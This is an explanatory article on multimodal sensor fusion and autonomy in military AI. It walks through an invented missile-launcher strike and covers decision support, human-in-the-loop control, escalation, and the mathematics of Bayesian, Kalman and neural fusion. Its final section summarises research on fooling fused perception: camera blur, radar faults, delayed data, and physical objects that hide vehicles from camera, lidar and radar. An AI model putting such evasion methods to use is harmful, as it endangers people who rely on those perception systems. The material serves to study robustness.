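# Multimodal fusion and autonomous decision-making in military AI

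## What the systems do, from the single weapon to national command

Multimodal fusion combines several types of data, called modalities, into one estimate of what is there and what it is doing. The modalities include video, infrared, radar, intercepted signals and text. Staff officers have long compared reports from different sources using maps, telephones and guesswork. Machine-learning models, which learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer as older software did, now do part of that work. Some of the same software also ranks targets, drafts plans or steers a weapon onto its target, which combines fusion with autonomous decision-making.

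Weapons that act alone existed before the current wave of AI. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect an enemy radar by its emissions and destroy it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the Harpy arguably meets today's American definition of an autonomous weapon. Military AI now performs a wider range of tasks. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a sample of mostly American products and proposals and sorted their tasks into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. A single product often spans these categories. For example, software that marks enemy vehicles on a map may also suggest what to do about them.

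### A suspected missile launcher

In this invented example, a state is fighting a limited border war against a nuclear-armed neighbour. A mobile launcher, a heavy truck that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile, may be hidden in woodland 80 kilometres behind the neighbour's lines. The numbers are also invented, but most of the software in the example resembles products that armed forces use or vendors advertise.

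A radar satellite, which works at night and through cloud, takes an image of the woodland. A detection model scans the image and draws a box around a long metallic object beside a barn. So far people have decided only where to search. *AI tool accelerates SAR image analysis with automated object detection* (Clarence Oxford, 2025) relays a claim by the satellite firm ICEYE and its partner SATIM that their product identifies vessels, aircraft and vehicles in radar images with over 90 percent accuracy. Even if that figure is right, most alarms in this search could be false, because launchers are rare. Suppose the search area holds 1,000 ordinary heavy trucks and two launchers. A model that finds 90 percent of launchers and mistakes 10 percent of ordinary trucks for launchers will raise about 102 alarms on average, of which fewer than two will be real.

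Launchers also move, and tracking them has required human skill. In covering a 2017 study that used deep learning to find Chinese surface-to-air missile sites, SpaceNews reported that a computer could find most of the fixed missile sites, but that people were still needed to track North Korea's mobile launchers, which hide in caves. The algorithms have improved a great deal since then, but satellites still cannot image launchers inside caves.

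The alarm triggers a closer look with other sensors. A drone films the barn in ordinary video and in infrared, a listening post picks up a short radio burst, and a villager writes online about a convoy in the night. A fusion model combines all of this and gives a probability of 0.87 that the object is a missile launcher. An analyst decides whether to accept the identification. She has reason to ask what data the model was trained on. If its training images showed launchers on dry open ground, a launcher under wet netting among trees is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings from above, which would not necessarily do well in Germany or Russia if it was trained on images of Houston. The analyst also has no sensor that can show whether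 the missile carries a nuclear warhead, and the 0.87 is only the probability that the object is a launcher.

The launcher's details now go into a decision support system, software that analyses data and recommends targets, plans or actions to a person who decides. (The American Maven Smart System is a prominent example.) It ranks the launcher third on a list and gives a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm. On request, it generates courses of action, which are plans that assign forces, routes, timing and weapons. The best one uses an aircraft that is 40 minutes away and carries a small bomb. Then infrared imagery shows the truck's engine warming up, so the analyst asks for options that use only what is already overhead. The system offers a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and dives into its target. Its warhead is larger, so the estimate of civilian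 harm rises.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a very similar exchange in their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*. They worry that a human formally authorises the strike after the software has shaped the choice. The commander sees two options because the system generated two, and she never sees the target it ranked fortieth. The concern is fair, but human staffs also frame choices for their commanders, and in the memo's own example the system flags the larger blast radius, which a hurried staff might have missed. Whether the software frames choices better than the staff does is an empirical question.

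The commander consults a legal adviser and has perhaps two minutes. If the system cannot strike until she approves, she is a human in the loop. If her headquarters had set the system to attack after 90 seconds unless she stopped it, she would be a human on the loop. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a risk in both arrangements, and a person in the loop who approves everything provides little oversight.

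She approves, and the munition flies to the barn, finds the truck with its own camera and dives. A model then assesses the damage from another satellite image. *Machine-Learning to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images*, from the US defence information centre DSIAC, describes one such model for buildings, which Spanish researchers built in 2021 to measure destruction in the Syrian civil war. Confirming that a burnt-out truck was a real launcher and not a decoy is a different task, and an analyst signs off the result.

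A language model condenses several hundred such reports into one page for the head of government. The only line about the launcher reads "Missile launcher destroyed, high confidence." It omits the 0.87 and the open question about the warhead. The leader must decide whether to continue the strikes, pause them or prepare for retaliation, and she may also have software that proposes what to do.

### Autonomy belongs to a function

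In the launcher case, the munition flew and steered itself but could not attack without the commander's approval. Calling the whole machine "autonomous" or "not autonomous" would hide this, because a weapon can have a great deal of autonomy in one function and none in another. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute, therefore examines autonomy by function: mobility, targeting, intelligence, the ability to work with other systems, and the monitoring of a machine's own condition.

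US Directive 3000.09, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from a person. The commander picked one particular truck, so her munition was semi-autonomous in US terms. If she had sent it to destroy any launcher it found within a ten-kilometre square, the same munition with the same software would have been an autonomous weapon.

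The boundary is less clear when the target moves. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. Whether it may then hunt for them one by one across the area is an open question. A person chose the formation, but no person chose the individual tank now on camera, and the American definition does not specify how tightly a "specific target group" must be bounded. The same problem arises if the launcher drives off while the munition is in the air and a similar truck is parked two kilometres down the road.

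A weapon may also be capable of more autonomy than its users allow it. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator on the loop. In practice, the operator must still decide whether to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. A change of settings or orders could turn such a drone from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without any new engineering. Outside observers would find the change hard to detect.

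Official language does not always keep to these distinctions. A revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, envisions a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. The doctrine contrasts this with current "human in the loop" practice, in which a human initiates actions. But a person is still in the loop when software initiates a strike proposal and then waits for human approval. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", and the doctrine keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing. The extent of the change depends on which actions the AI may initiate, which the Bloomberg report does not specify.

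### What "adaptable" means

Armies and vendors praise systems as adaptable, and the word covers three rather different properties.

Engineers can retrain a system between missions. When the neighbour starts covering its launchers with a new kind of netting, the engineers collect images of it, train the detection model on them, test the new version and send it to the units. The model does not change while it is in use, so the units use the same version that the engineers tested. However, the units have to wait for the update, and somebody has to obtain the images.

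A system may also adjust itself in use. The munition's tracking software can update its picture of the truck as the light changes, and a fusion model can give less weight to satellite navigation once it detects jamming. This works at a speed that no retraining cycle can match. But the system that strikes is no longer quite the system that the testers examined, and an enemy who understands how it adjusts may be able to lead it astray. (A drone that merely flies around an obstacle has adapted only in a loose sense. Its program was the same before and after.)

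Lastly, one general model may serve many tasks. Large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text, made this practical. Probasco and colleagues describe demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, looks up facts about the countries at war, analyses intelligence, generates courses of action and sends commands to an uncrewed vehicle. They object to the open-ended scope, not to the use of language models in decision support itself. A tester can check a model against a defined set of tasks, but operators with a conversational assistant will tend to use it for tasks that nobody has checked. If a model summarises radio intercepts well, that is only weak evidence that it will give good advice on whether to fire.

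### Three levels of war

Military writers divide war into levels. The tactical level covers single engagements, the operational level covers campaigns made of many engagements, and the strategic level covers national decisions on war, peace and nuclear weapons. The launcher appears at every level, but the conditions under which software could learn to give good advice about it change from the tactical level to the strategic. The entries below are rough generalisations.

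| | Tactical | Operational | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision in the launcher case | Strike this truck or not | How to hunt the neighbour's missile force for a month | Whether to continue, widen or end the war |
| Time available | Seconds to hours | Days to weeks | Often days or longer, but minutes in a nuclear alert |
| Past data | Many images and test firings, fewer from combat | Good supply records, few comparable campaigns | A small number of crises, each unlike the others |
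| Feedback on errors | Often within hours | After weeks, mixed with other causes | After years, or never |
| Cost of a mistake | Lives and equipment, occasionally far more | A failed campaign | Possibly national survival |

Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies three categories from classical decision theory to these differences. Under certainty, the outcome of each option is known. Under risk, several outcomes are possible and past data give their probabilities. Under uncertainty, neither the outcomes nor their probabilities are reliably known. A ballistic calculation comes close to certainty, and he cites the Excalibur guided artillery shell, which has a probable error of under two metres. Detecting vehicles in drone video falls under risk. Whether allies will stay in a war as casualties mount falls under uncertainty, where he expects AI to do worst. The paper is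 a conceptual analysis with no new data, so it gives a reason for this expectation but does not measure how AI's performance differs across the three categories.

The scheme does not match the levels neatly, either. The strike on the launcher involves all of these conditions at once. The munition's flight path is close to certain, the identification is a risk, and the possibility that the neighbour parked a decoy there to draw fire is an uncertainty. An enemy can also change a problem from one condition to another. If the neighbour jams satellite navigation, even the flight path can no longer be calculated from known inputs. And even strategic planning includes some predictable calculations about fuel and ammunition.

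Even so, there are good reasons to doubt that tactical success will carry over to higher levels of command. One is that there are fewer examples to learn from. Probasco and colleagues compare weather forecasting, which draws on vast numbers of precise measurements and well-understood physics, with the prediction of uprisings, for which there are at most hundreds of historical cases. A general language model may be less limited by this shortage than a model built only to predict uprisings, because it has also been trained on histories, memoirs and theory, but there are still few outcomes against which to check its predictions.

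Feedback matters as much. A crew learns within the hour whether a munition hit its target, and engineers can correct the software after a few hundred such results. A leader who widens a war that then ends badly never learns what would have happened had she held back, so neither she nor her software can be sure the decision was a mistake. Reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward, gets around the shortage of real trials by using simulated ones. Ogîgău-Neamțiu cites an AI from the firm Heron Systems that beat human F-16 pilots in simulated dogfights, but he notes that it remains uncertain whether even this skill would transfer to real air combat. Air combat can at least be simulated from known physics, whereas a simulation of a neighbouring government depends on its programmers' assumptions about how governments behave.

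The goals differ too. A program can optimise for "destroy the launcher with the least harm to civilians". The state's real aim is presumably to end the war on tolerable terms without a nuclear exchange, and the best tactical answer may work against it. One way decision support might fail, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, is that the software recommends escalatory courses of action because its tactical optimisation takes too little account of political consequences. This could happen even if every component worked as its designers intended.

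### Forms of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is deliberate when someone intends it. For example, if both sides have so far left each other's missile forces alone, a leader who orders a strike on the other side's missiles to raise the pressure is escalating deliberately. Germany also escalated deliberately when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War.

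Inadvertent escalation occurs when an intended act has an unexpected effect. Suppose the commander meant to destroy a conventional weapon, but the neighbour uses the same trucks for its nuclear missiles. Its leaders may think the strike begins a campaign against their second-strike capability, which is their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. They may then feel pressed to use those weapons before they lose them. In 1950, United Nations forces deliberately advanced into North Korea, and China entered the war in response, a possibility American leaders had considered and dismissed.

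Accidental escalation starts with an unintended act. For example, a munition might lose track of the truck it was targeting and hit a bus, or a fusion model might misidentify a crane as a launcher. On 24 August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and the exchange contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities.

These cases need different remedies. Threats of retaliation may deter a deliberate step but cannot deter a step that nobody knows they are taking. Better sensors and more reliable software should reduce accidents such as the strike on the crane, but they would not have helped the commander who hit the truck she aimed at and misjudged what it meant to the other side. She needed to know what the neighbour feared, but data on this are scarce and the neighbour has reasons not to reveal it.

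Different kinds of evidence answer different questions about how such systems perform. Theory can establish when an additional sensor should improve an estimate and when it may make it worse. Laboratory tests measure how closely real models match the theory on data the experimenters chose. Military exercises show whether soldiers can use the results in the field against a simulated opponent. Wartime use involves a real enemy, but those who report the successes often have a stake in them. Investigations of failures can trace a death back through software, training and orders, but they cannot give a failure rate because nobody investigates the cases where nothing went wrong. Researchers need experiments with people to learn how a confidence score or a deadline affects human judgement. In simulated crises, they can give a language model the role of a leader and run the same confrontation hundreds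 of times to see how often it escalates and under what conditions, though how much this reveals about a real crisis remains an open question.

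## The theory of combining sensors and when it fails

In the launcher case, no single source was enough for the analyst to identify what stood beside the barn. *Multi Sensor Data Fusion* (Durrant-Whyte, 2001), a set of course notes from the University of Sydney, treats this as normal. No source is perfect and complete, so an observer must infer the state of the world from several imperfect ones.

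Combining sensors helps because they have different weaknesses. Cloud, for example, hides a truck from an ordinary camera but not from a radar. It also helps when sensors measure the same thing, because their random errors tend to cancel. If one sensor places the truck too far north, another with unrelated errors is as likely to place it too far south as too far north. This works only if the errors are unrelated, and many fusion failures happen because they aren't.

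### Working out what the object is

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives, and it is easiest to follow in odds. A probability of 10 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting a report if the vehicle is a launcher, divided by the probability of getting the same report if it is not. Suppose the software that examines the drone's video correctly identifies 80 percent of launchers but also marks 10 percent of other heavy trucks as launchers. A report of a launcher then has a likelihood ratio of 8.

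If the prior probability that the vehicle is a launcher was 10 percent, the camera report raises the odds from 1:9 to 8:9, or a probability of 47 percent. If a radar with a likelihood ratio of 5 also reports a launcher, and its errors are independent of the camera's, the odds rise to 40:9, or 82 percent. The radar report alone would have given only 36 percent, so combining two mediocre reports produces fairly strong evidence.

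The initial probability matters as much as the sensors. In the satellite search described earlier, fewer than two of about 102 alarms were real. The same camera and radar reports would raise the probability that any given alarm was real to about 42 percent, instead of 82 percent.

Now suppose the radar report is replaced by a written report of a launcher from an analyst in a neighbouring brigade who watched the same drone video. The fusion program counts it as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, so the odds become 64 to 9, or 88 percent. The right answer is still 47 percent, because the report adds no new information. The analyst in the launcher case who received a probability of 0.87 could not tell from that number whether it rested on several independent sources or on one video counted twice.

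Separate devices do not guarantee independence either. The reports must be independent given the vehicle's true identity. If the shape of a timber lorry with a long load causes both the camera and the radar to misidentify it, their errors are correlated even though two companies built the sensors.

### Working out where it is

The same reasoning applies to position. Suppose one sensor locates the truck with a typical error of 30 metres and another with a typical error of 40 metres. ("Typical error" here means the standard deviation, and its square is the variance.) If the errors are independent, the best combination weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, which gives 64 percent of the weight to the better sensor. The typical error of the result follows from

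1/24² = 1/30² + 1/40²

The combined error is therefore 24 metres, so adding the poorer sensor gives a more accurate estimate than using the better one alone. But if both errors come from the same faulty map, they point the same way and do not cancel. The same weights then produce a typical error of nearly 34 metres, worse than the better sensor alone, while the formula still gives 24.

A moving truck needs one more step. The Kalman filter, the basis of most multi-sensor estimation according to Durrant-Whyte, alternates between prediction and correction. From the last estimate of position and speed, the filter predicts where the truck should be now. When a measurement arrives, it moves the prediction part of the way towards it:

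new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The gain, K, lies between 0 and 1 in this simple case. It is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the variances of the prediction and the measurement, so the filter relies more on the measurement when the prediction is relatively uncertain. If the filter predicts that the truck is 1,000 metres past a bridge, give or take 40, and a radar measures 1,050 metres, give or take 30, K is 0.64. The new estimate is 1,032 metres, with an error of 24 metres. The filter then predicts the next position, with a larger error to allow for braking and turns, and the cycle repeats.

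Julier and Uhlmann (1997), in *A New Extension of the Kalman Filter to Nonlinear Systems*, attribute the Kalman filter's popularity to its simplicity, optimality, tractability and robustness, but note that it is hard to apply to nonlinear systems. Even converting a radar's distance and angle measurements to map coordinates is nonlinear. Engineers usually substitute straight-line approximations. The particle filter instead replaces the single estimate with a large set of weighted guesses, which requires a lot of computing. Simon Maskell, writing in the magazine *ISIF Perspectives on Information Fusion* (2023), recalls that researchers hoped particle filters would help track objects from bearings alone. The gains were arguably small because the difficulty lay in the problem rather than the filters, which cannot recover a distance that no sensor measured.

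Targets also change their behaviour. An established way to track them is to run several Kalman filters in parallel, for example one for steady motion and one for turns, and to shift weight between them as reports come in. Henk Blom and colleagues describe in ISIF Perspectives on Information Fusion how this method became part of a European air traffic system that centres in more than 40 countries now use. They also note that a false measurement can look like the start of a manoeuvre. This problem matters much more in war, where targets, unlike airliners, may try to confuse the radar.

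### Matching, aligning and labelling the reports

All this arithmetic assumes that the reports concern the same object, so a fusion program must first match reports to objects, a step called data association. Suppose the radar detects two trucks 60 metres apart and the drone films only one. The simplest method assigns the video to the nearest radar track. Probabilistic association divides it between both tracks according to how well it fits each, and multiple hypothesis tracking keeps both assignments open until later reports favour one. A wrong match can do more damage than a poor measurement. If the warm engine belongs to a tractor parked beside a cold dummy, the program may combine the dummy's shape with the tractor's heat and report a launcher that does not exist.

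The reports must also refer to the same time and the same coordinates. A truck at 36 kilometres an hour covers ten metres a second, so a report that is 30 seconds old can be 300 metres out, which makes an accuracy of 24 metres meaningless. A filter can predict the current position from an old report, but only if the report includes the time of the observation, not just the time the message arrived. A drone camera with a pointing error of one degree misplaces an object five kilometres away by almost 90 metres, and averaging more frames from the same camera will not remove that error.

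For these reasons, each item needs a label with its age, its sensor and any earlier reports that went into it. The age is needed because the villager's photograph of a convoy may be a year old. If the label on the brigade analyst's report identifies the video she watched, a program can leave her report out of the multiplication and avoid the mistake described above.

### Double counting in networks

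Labels are hard to maintain once many units exchange conclusions instead of raw data. Headquarters A sends its estimate to headquarters B, which combines it with its own and sends the result back. If A treats the reply as new evidence, it counts some of its own data twice. Four copies of a single position with an error of 30 metres, treated as independent, would produce a stated error of 15 metres, although no sensor had made a new measurement.

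Copying is the most obvious cause, but the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists others, such as two estimates that rely on the same map or the same prior belief. The estimates can also share an assumption about movement. If two trackers both predict that the truck will keep going, both will overshoot when it brakes.

*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) gives the example of road vehicles that share estimates of where other cars and pedestrians are. It argues that keeping track of which sensor supplied which information quickly becomes impossible in such a network. Military networks have the same problem, and an intelligence service may also deliberately remove a report's origin to protect its source. The partner that receives the report then cannot tell whether it has already seen the underlying data.

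Units can limit the damage by sending each other only what is new since the last message. If they know how strongly two estimates are correlated, they can also include the correlation in the weights. But *Estimating and exploiting the degree of independent information in distributed data fusion* (Julier, 2009) states that globally optimal solutions exist only in highly restricted circumstances.

Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann developed in the 1990s, is the cautious remedy for cases where nobody knows the correlation. For a single coordinate, the formula is

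1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the errors of the two estimates, σ is the error of the result, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1 that the program picks to minimise σ. The formula differs from the one for independent errors only in that the weights add up to 1, so two reports never count as more evidence than one. With errors of 30 and 40 metres, the best choice is ω = 1, which discards the poorer sensor and gives an error of 30 metres.

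Covariance intersection is more useful when a position has more than one coordinate. Suppose a camera south of the barn locates the truck to within 10 metres from east to west but only 100 metres from north to south, and a camera to the west does the reverse. Covariance intersection gives an error of about 14 metres in each direction, compared with about 10 metres if the cameras' errors were known to be independent. Forsling and colleagues make the general point that the method helps most when each estimate is good where the other is bad, and least when the two are alike.

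Their central result is that the stated error will not be smaller than the actual one, whatever the correlation, as long as no incoming estimate understates its own error. This guarantee reduces precision. *State Estimation* (2026) points out that the method treats all data as totally correlated, so it cannot exploit information that is independent. Researchers have since proposed compromises that assume less extreme correlations. The method also requires each estimate to have a stated error, so it cannot handle a villager's post, which has none.

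### Fusion inside neural networks

Neural networks learn from examples how to combine data, so their designers do not need to write down a likelihood ratio for every sensor. The designers must still decide where in the network to combine the modalities.

In early fusion, the network receives raw or barely processed data from all sensors as one input. In late fusion, a separate model processes each modality, and the system combines the models' predictions, for instance by averaging or voting. In intermediate fusion, an encoder first turns each modality into lists of numbers that represent its content, and further layers combine these lists. According to *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026), intermediate fusion is the dominant approach because it is flexible.

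The best fusion method depends on what information the modalities provide jointly. *InfMasking* (2026) distinguishes information that several modalities share, information that only one of them has, and information that emerges only when they are examined together. An example of the last kind is a radar track that moves at 50 kilometres an hour across the spot where the video shows a parked truck. Each reading is unremarkable alone, but together they mean that there are two objects or that one sensor is wrong. Late fusion can miss this because each model reduces its data to something like "truck, 0.6" before the outputs are combined.

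Late fusion by averaging also differs from Bayes' rule. In the launcher example, the camera alone gives 47 percent and the radar alone 36 percent. Their average is 41 percent, but the correct answer for independent sensors is 82 percent. If the second report instead repeats the camera footage, the average stays at 47 percent, which is correct. Much like covariance intersection, averaging loses the benefit of independent evidence but protects against counting the same evidence twice.

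Cross-attention is a common technique for intermediate fusion. The network compares the numbers for one part of the video, say the patch around the barn, with the numbers for every part of the radar data. It weights each radar element by how relevant it appears and adds the weighted result to the patch's representation. The weights change from case to case, so radar can count for more at night. The computation grows quickly as modalities are added. *A Comparison of Fusion Techniques for Multi-Modal Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes a design that applies cross-attention in both directions between every pair of modalities, which takes six streams per layer for three modalities. Five modalities would take 20. A variant that needs less computation passes everything through a few shared lists of numbers, and it did better than full cross-attention on two collections of video with sound.

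Images and text can also share one representation. CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, learned from pictures and their captions to place a picture and a matching description close together in the same numerical space. A user can then type "missile launcher under netting" and find similar images without anyone having labelled launchers by hand. In IT-Branschen's *Ethical challenge with multimodal AI for military use*, Edward Tjörnhammar of the Swedish Defence Research Agency gives the similar example of a network that can connect an image of a tank with a written description of one. Good results on everyday pictures do not show how well such a model will perform in a specialised field, a question that the master's thesis *Multi-Modal Learning for Threat Analysis* (Andreasson and Dass Raj, 2022) examined for security intelligence. A close match also does not confirm that a caption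 is true, since an old photograph of a launcher will closely match a caption that falsely places it in last night's convoy.

The table shows what tends to happen when an input fails. Training can change each entry.

| | Early fusion | Intermediate fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main gain | Can learn links between raw signals | Can learn links and adjust weights case by case | Engineers can test or replace each model separately |
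| Input missing | Leaves a hole in the single input the network expects | Network can skip it, if training included such gaps | Other verdicts remain, but the old weights may no longer suit them |
| Input late | Mixes old and new data from the start | Can allow for age if the data carry times and training covered delays | System can discount or drop an old verdict |
| Input false | Can distort everything that follows | May receive a high weight if it resembles useful data | Affects one verdict, which may still swing the total |

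Published comparisons broadly agree about early fusion but vary more on late fusion. *M2I2HA* (2026) lists misalignment in time and space, noise and high cost among the drawbacks of early fusion. *UL-DD* (2025), a paper on a drowsiness-detection dataset, says that late fusion handles noise in a single modality better, whereas *CLARGA* (2025) says that early and late fusion both struggle with missing inputs. These assessments come mostly from research on civilian tasks, in which nobody was trying to corrupt the sensors.

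Designers can prepare a network for missing modalities by withholding some at random during training, so that it learns to work with the rest. They can also mark the gap explicitly. *Pose-Aware Multimodal Automatic Tagging for Greek Traditional Music* (2026) labels recordings partly from dancers' movements and uses a learned placeholder when no usable dancer appears. *Unsupervised Learning for Missing Modalities in Multimodal Learning* (2026) instead estimates the missing data and then fuses as usual. This last approach would need care in a military system, because a radar return inferred from video contains no new evidence about the truck. Treating it as a radar report would count the video evidence twice.

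Sensor data in war also does not go missing at random. A radar may stop providing data because the enemy is jamming it, and the enemy is most likely to jam where there is something to hide. A network that has learned to ignore a missing radar will ignore that clue too. False data is even harder to handle than missing data, because a high attention weight means only that similar data was useful in training, so a good forgery can also receive a high weight.

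### From signals to intentions

In the late 1980s, a data fusion group under the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), an American military research body, drew up a model that sorts fusion tasks into levels. Alan Steinberg and four colleagues, several of whom shaped the model, trace its history in ISIF Perspectives on Information Fusion, where they remark drily, "We made it up." In the revised version they describe, the levels differ by what the system estimates:

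- Level 0 covers signals and features, such as a bright return in a radar image.
- Level 1 covers individual objects: a launcher at these coordinates, moving north.
- Level 2 covers relationships, for example that the launcher belongs with a fuel truck and a command post.
- Level 3 covers possible courses of events and their consequences, including whether the crew is about to fire.
- Level 4 covers the system's own condition, such as a camera that has drifted out of alignment.

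The original model defined level 4 as refining the fusion process, and some researchers have added a level 5 for the human user. Steinberg and his colleagues warn against treating the levels as a fixed sequence. A machine-learning model may infer a situation directly from measurements, and knowledge of the situation may help identify an object.

That last route can be circular. Suppose software at level 3 rates an attack as likely, which leads the program at level 1 to raise its prior for launchers from 10 to 30 percent. The same camera and radar reports now yield a 94 percent probability of a launcher instead of 82. If that higher probability then goes back to level 3 as further evidence of an attack, the system is counting its own earlier assessment as new evidence.

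Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* places threat assessment at level 3, where intentions also belong. Engineers can estimate a position sensor's error by parking a truck at a surveyed point and measuring its position a few hundred times. Nobody can do the same for a crew's intention to fire, because the crew's commander may not have decided when the observation is made, and the truth may stay unknown even afterwards.

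The visible signs are also ambiguous. Suppose crews warm up the engine 90 percent of the time before they fire and 90 percent of the time before they drive off to hide. The warm engine then has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two explanations and doesn't help distinguish them, however clear the infrared image. More sensors would only make it more certain that the engine is warm. The crew can also act to mislead an observer, and may change its plans because it has heard the drone.

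Steinberg and his colleagues object to strictly dividing fusion into a low level that uses numbers and a high level that uses concepts, because numerical methods can work at any level. They are right about the methods, since Bayes' rule applies to inferring intentions just as it does to identifying trucks. But someone has to supply the likelihood ratios, and for intentions these are mostly judgements about people.

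### What the theory guarantees

If the prior, the likelihood ratios and the independence assumption are all correct, Bayes' rule gives probabilities that match reality, so 82 percent of the vehicles rated at 82 percent will be launchers. A related result in decision theory is that free additional evidence cannot, on average, make decisions worse for someone who uses it correctly. A misleading report may still lead to a bad strike.

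The rule also divides probability only among the explanations that someone has listed. Suppose the neighbour has built decoys that look exactly like launchers to both camera and radar, and that before the two reports, the vehicle beside the barn had a 10 percent chance of being a launcher and a 10 percent chance of being a decoy. The reports then give a 45 percent probability of a launcher, not 82. Adding more sensors that the decoy also fools can never raise this above 50 percent, whereas a program without "decoy" on its list would calculate a probability approaching 100 percent.

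For tracking, the Kalman filter gives the smallest average squared error if motion and measurement follow linear equations and the random errors are Gaussian (bell-shaped) and of known size. Covariance intersection can combine estimates without knowing how their errors are correlated, but it assumes that no input understates its own error, so it does not protect against a spoofed position with a stated error of five metres.

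Branko Ristic, also in ISIF Perspectives on Information Fusion, doubts that anyone can supply precise models for some of these quantities. For instance, the chance that a radar detects an object at a given range depends on the weather and the object's size and reflectivity, and much of this is unknown. He recommends possibility theory, which replaces exact probabilities with looser statements about what is possible, though he does not think it solves every problem. He cites a study of tracking from bearings alone, in which a filter based on possibility theory performed the same as the ordinary filter when the model was right and lost the target much less often when the model was wrong.

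Learned fusion has no equivalent general guarantee that its probabilities are right. Statistical methods can provide error limits for a trained network, but the usual ones require new cases to resemble those used for calibration, and an enemy who changes the netting or the radio procedures breaks that condition. Only measurement can show how inaccurate real models' probabilities are.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends checking a tracker by comparing the gaps between its predictions and the measurements with the gaps that its stated errors imply. If a tracker states an error of 24 metres and the reports keep landing much further away than that allows, somebody has overlooked a correlation, a timing error or a source of noise. Operators can run this test during a war because it doesn't require them to know the target's true position, but it will not detect a decoy whose position every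 sensor reports correctly.

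## Laboratory tests of fused perception and adaptation

Researchers test how much a fused system depends on each sensor by damaging one sensor's data, leaving the rest unchanged and measuring the result. Many of these experiments use recordings from civilian cars. Other road users do not hide, and most are tens of metres away rather than kilometres, so the percentages will not apply directly to a battlefield. The causes of failure are more likely to apply, since military developers can use the same kinds of network.

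### Damage to one sensor

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models that combine a camera with radar. RADIANT and CRN detect objects around a car, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate distances. They altered the camera images in eight ways: three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur, and the distortion caused by an extra lens in front of the camera. They altered the radar data by falsifying distances, adding false points and deleting real ones. In each test, they altered data from only one of the two sensors.

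The table shows the effects of one kind of motion blur and two kinds of radar damage, as percentage changes calculated from the paper's figures. The detection score is mean average precision, which rises when a model finds more of the objects and falls when it raises more false alarms.

| Model and measure | Mild camera blur | Strong camera blur | 70% of radar points deleted | Radar distances wrong by 200% |
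|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT, detection score | −20% | −25% | −3% | −4% |
| CRN, detection score | −14% | −25% | −3% | −8% |
| RC-PDA, distance error | +48% | +175% | +4% | +21% |
| Cam&mmWave, distance error | +251% | +412% | +3% | +13% |
| DORN, distance error | +104% | +333% | +2% | +17% |

The paper gives two sets of camera results for RC-PDA, and the table uses the set with the lower error. The paper's most striking figure, a 251 percent rise in error from the mildest blur, applies only to Cam&mmWave, but blur degraded every model more than either kind of radar fault did.

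Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how the models use radar. A camera image has a value at every pixel, but the car's radar returns only scattered points, so designers build the models around the image. A detection model commonly proposes objects from the image and keeps only the radar points that match a proposal. A false radar point in an empty field matches no proposal, so the model discards it. The models also give little weight to low-confidence radar points.

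This design protects against bad radar data, but if blur hides a vehicle from the camera, the model may have no proposal that a genuine radar return could support. The small losses from deleting radar points therefore partly reflect how little the models use radar, so they are not evidence that radar is a good backup.

The comparison between sensors is limited because no common scale equates a given amount of blur with the loss of 70 percent of radar points. The experiment also cannot show whether a camera alone would have done worse, because all five models use fusion.

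Genuine sensor data can also impair perception if it arrives late. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes an experiment with cameras and lidar, which measures distances with a laser. Delaying the lidar data by one frame cut a fusion model's detection score by up to 88.5 percent, and delaying the camera data by three frames cut tracking accuracy by 73 percent.

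### Objects that mislead several sensors

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested a common argument for fusion, that an enemy would have to fool every sensor at the same time. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, they designed objects that misled both sensors in driving systems that combine cameras and lidar, and confirmed the effect with 3D-printed copies and real devices. According to Li and colleagues, the objects evaded every fusion-based detector in the test. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) later showed that an attacker might not need to fool both sensors, by attacking advanced camera-lidar models through the camera alone.

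In 2024, Yi Zhu and colleagues extended the attack to camera, lidar and radar together, using one type of cheap object. According to the abstract, quoted in Robophilosophy's *Malicious Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles*, two small objects continuously hid a vehicle from the perception system on a real-world testbed.

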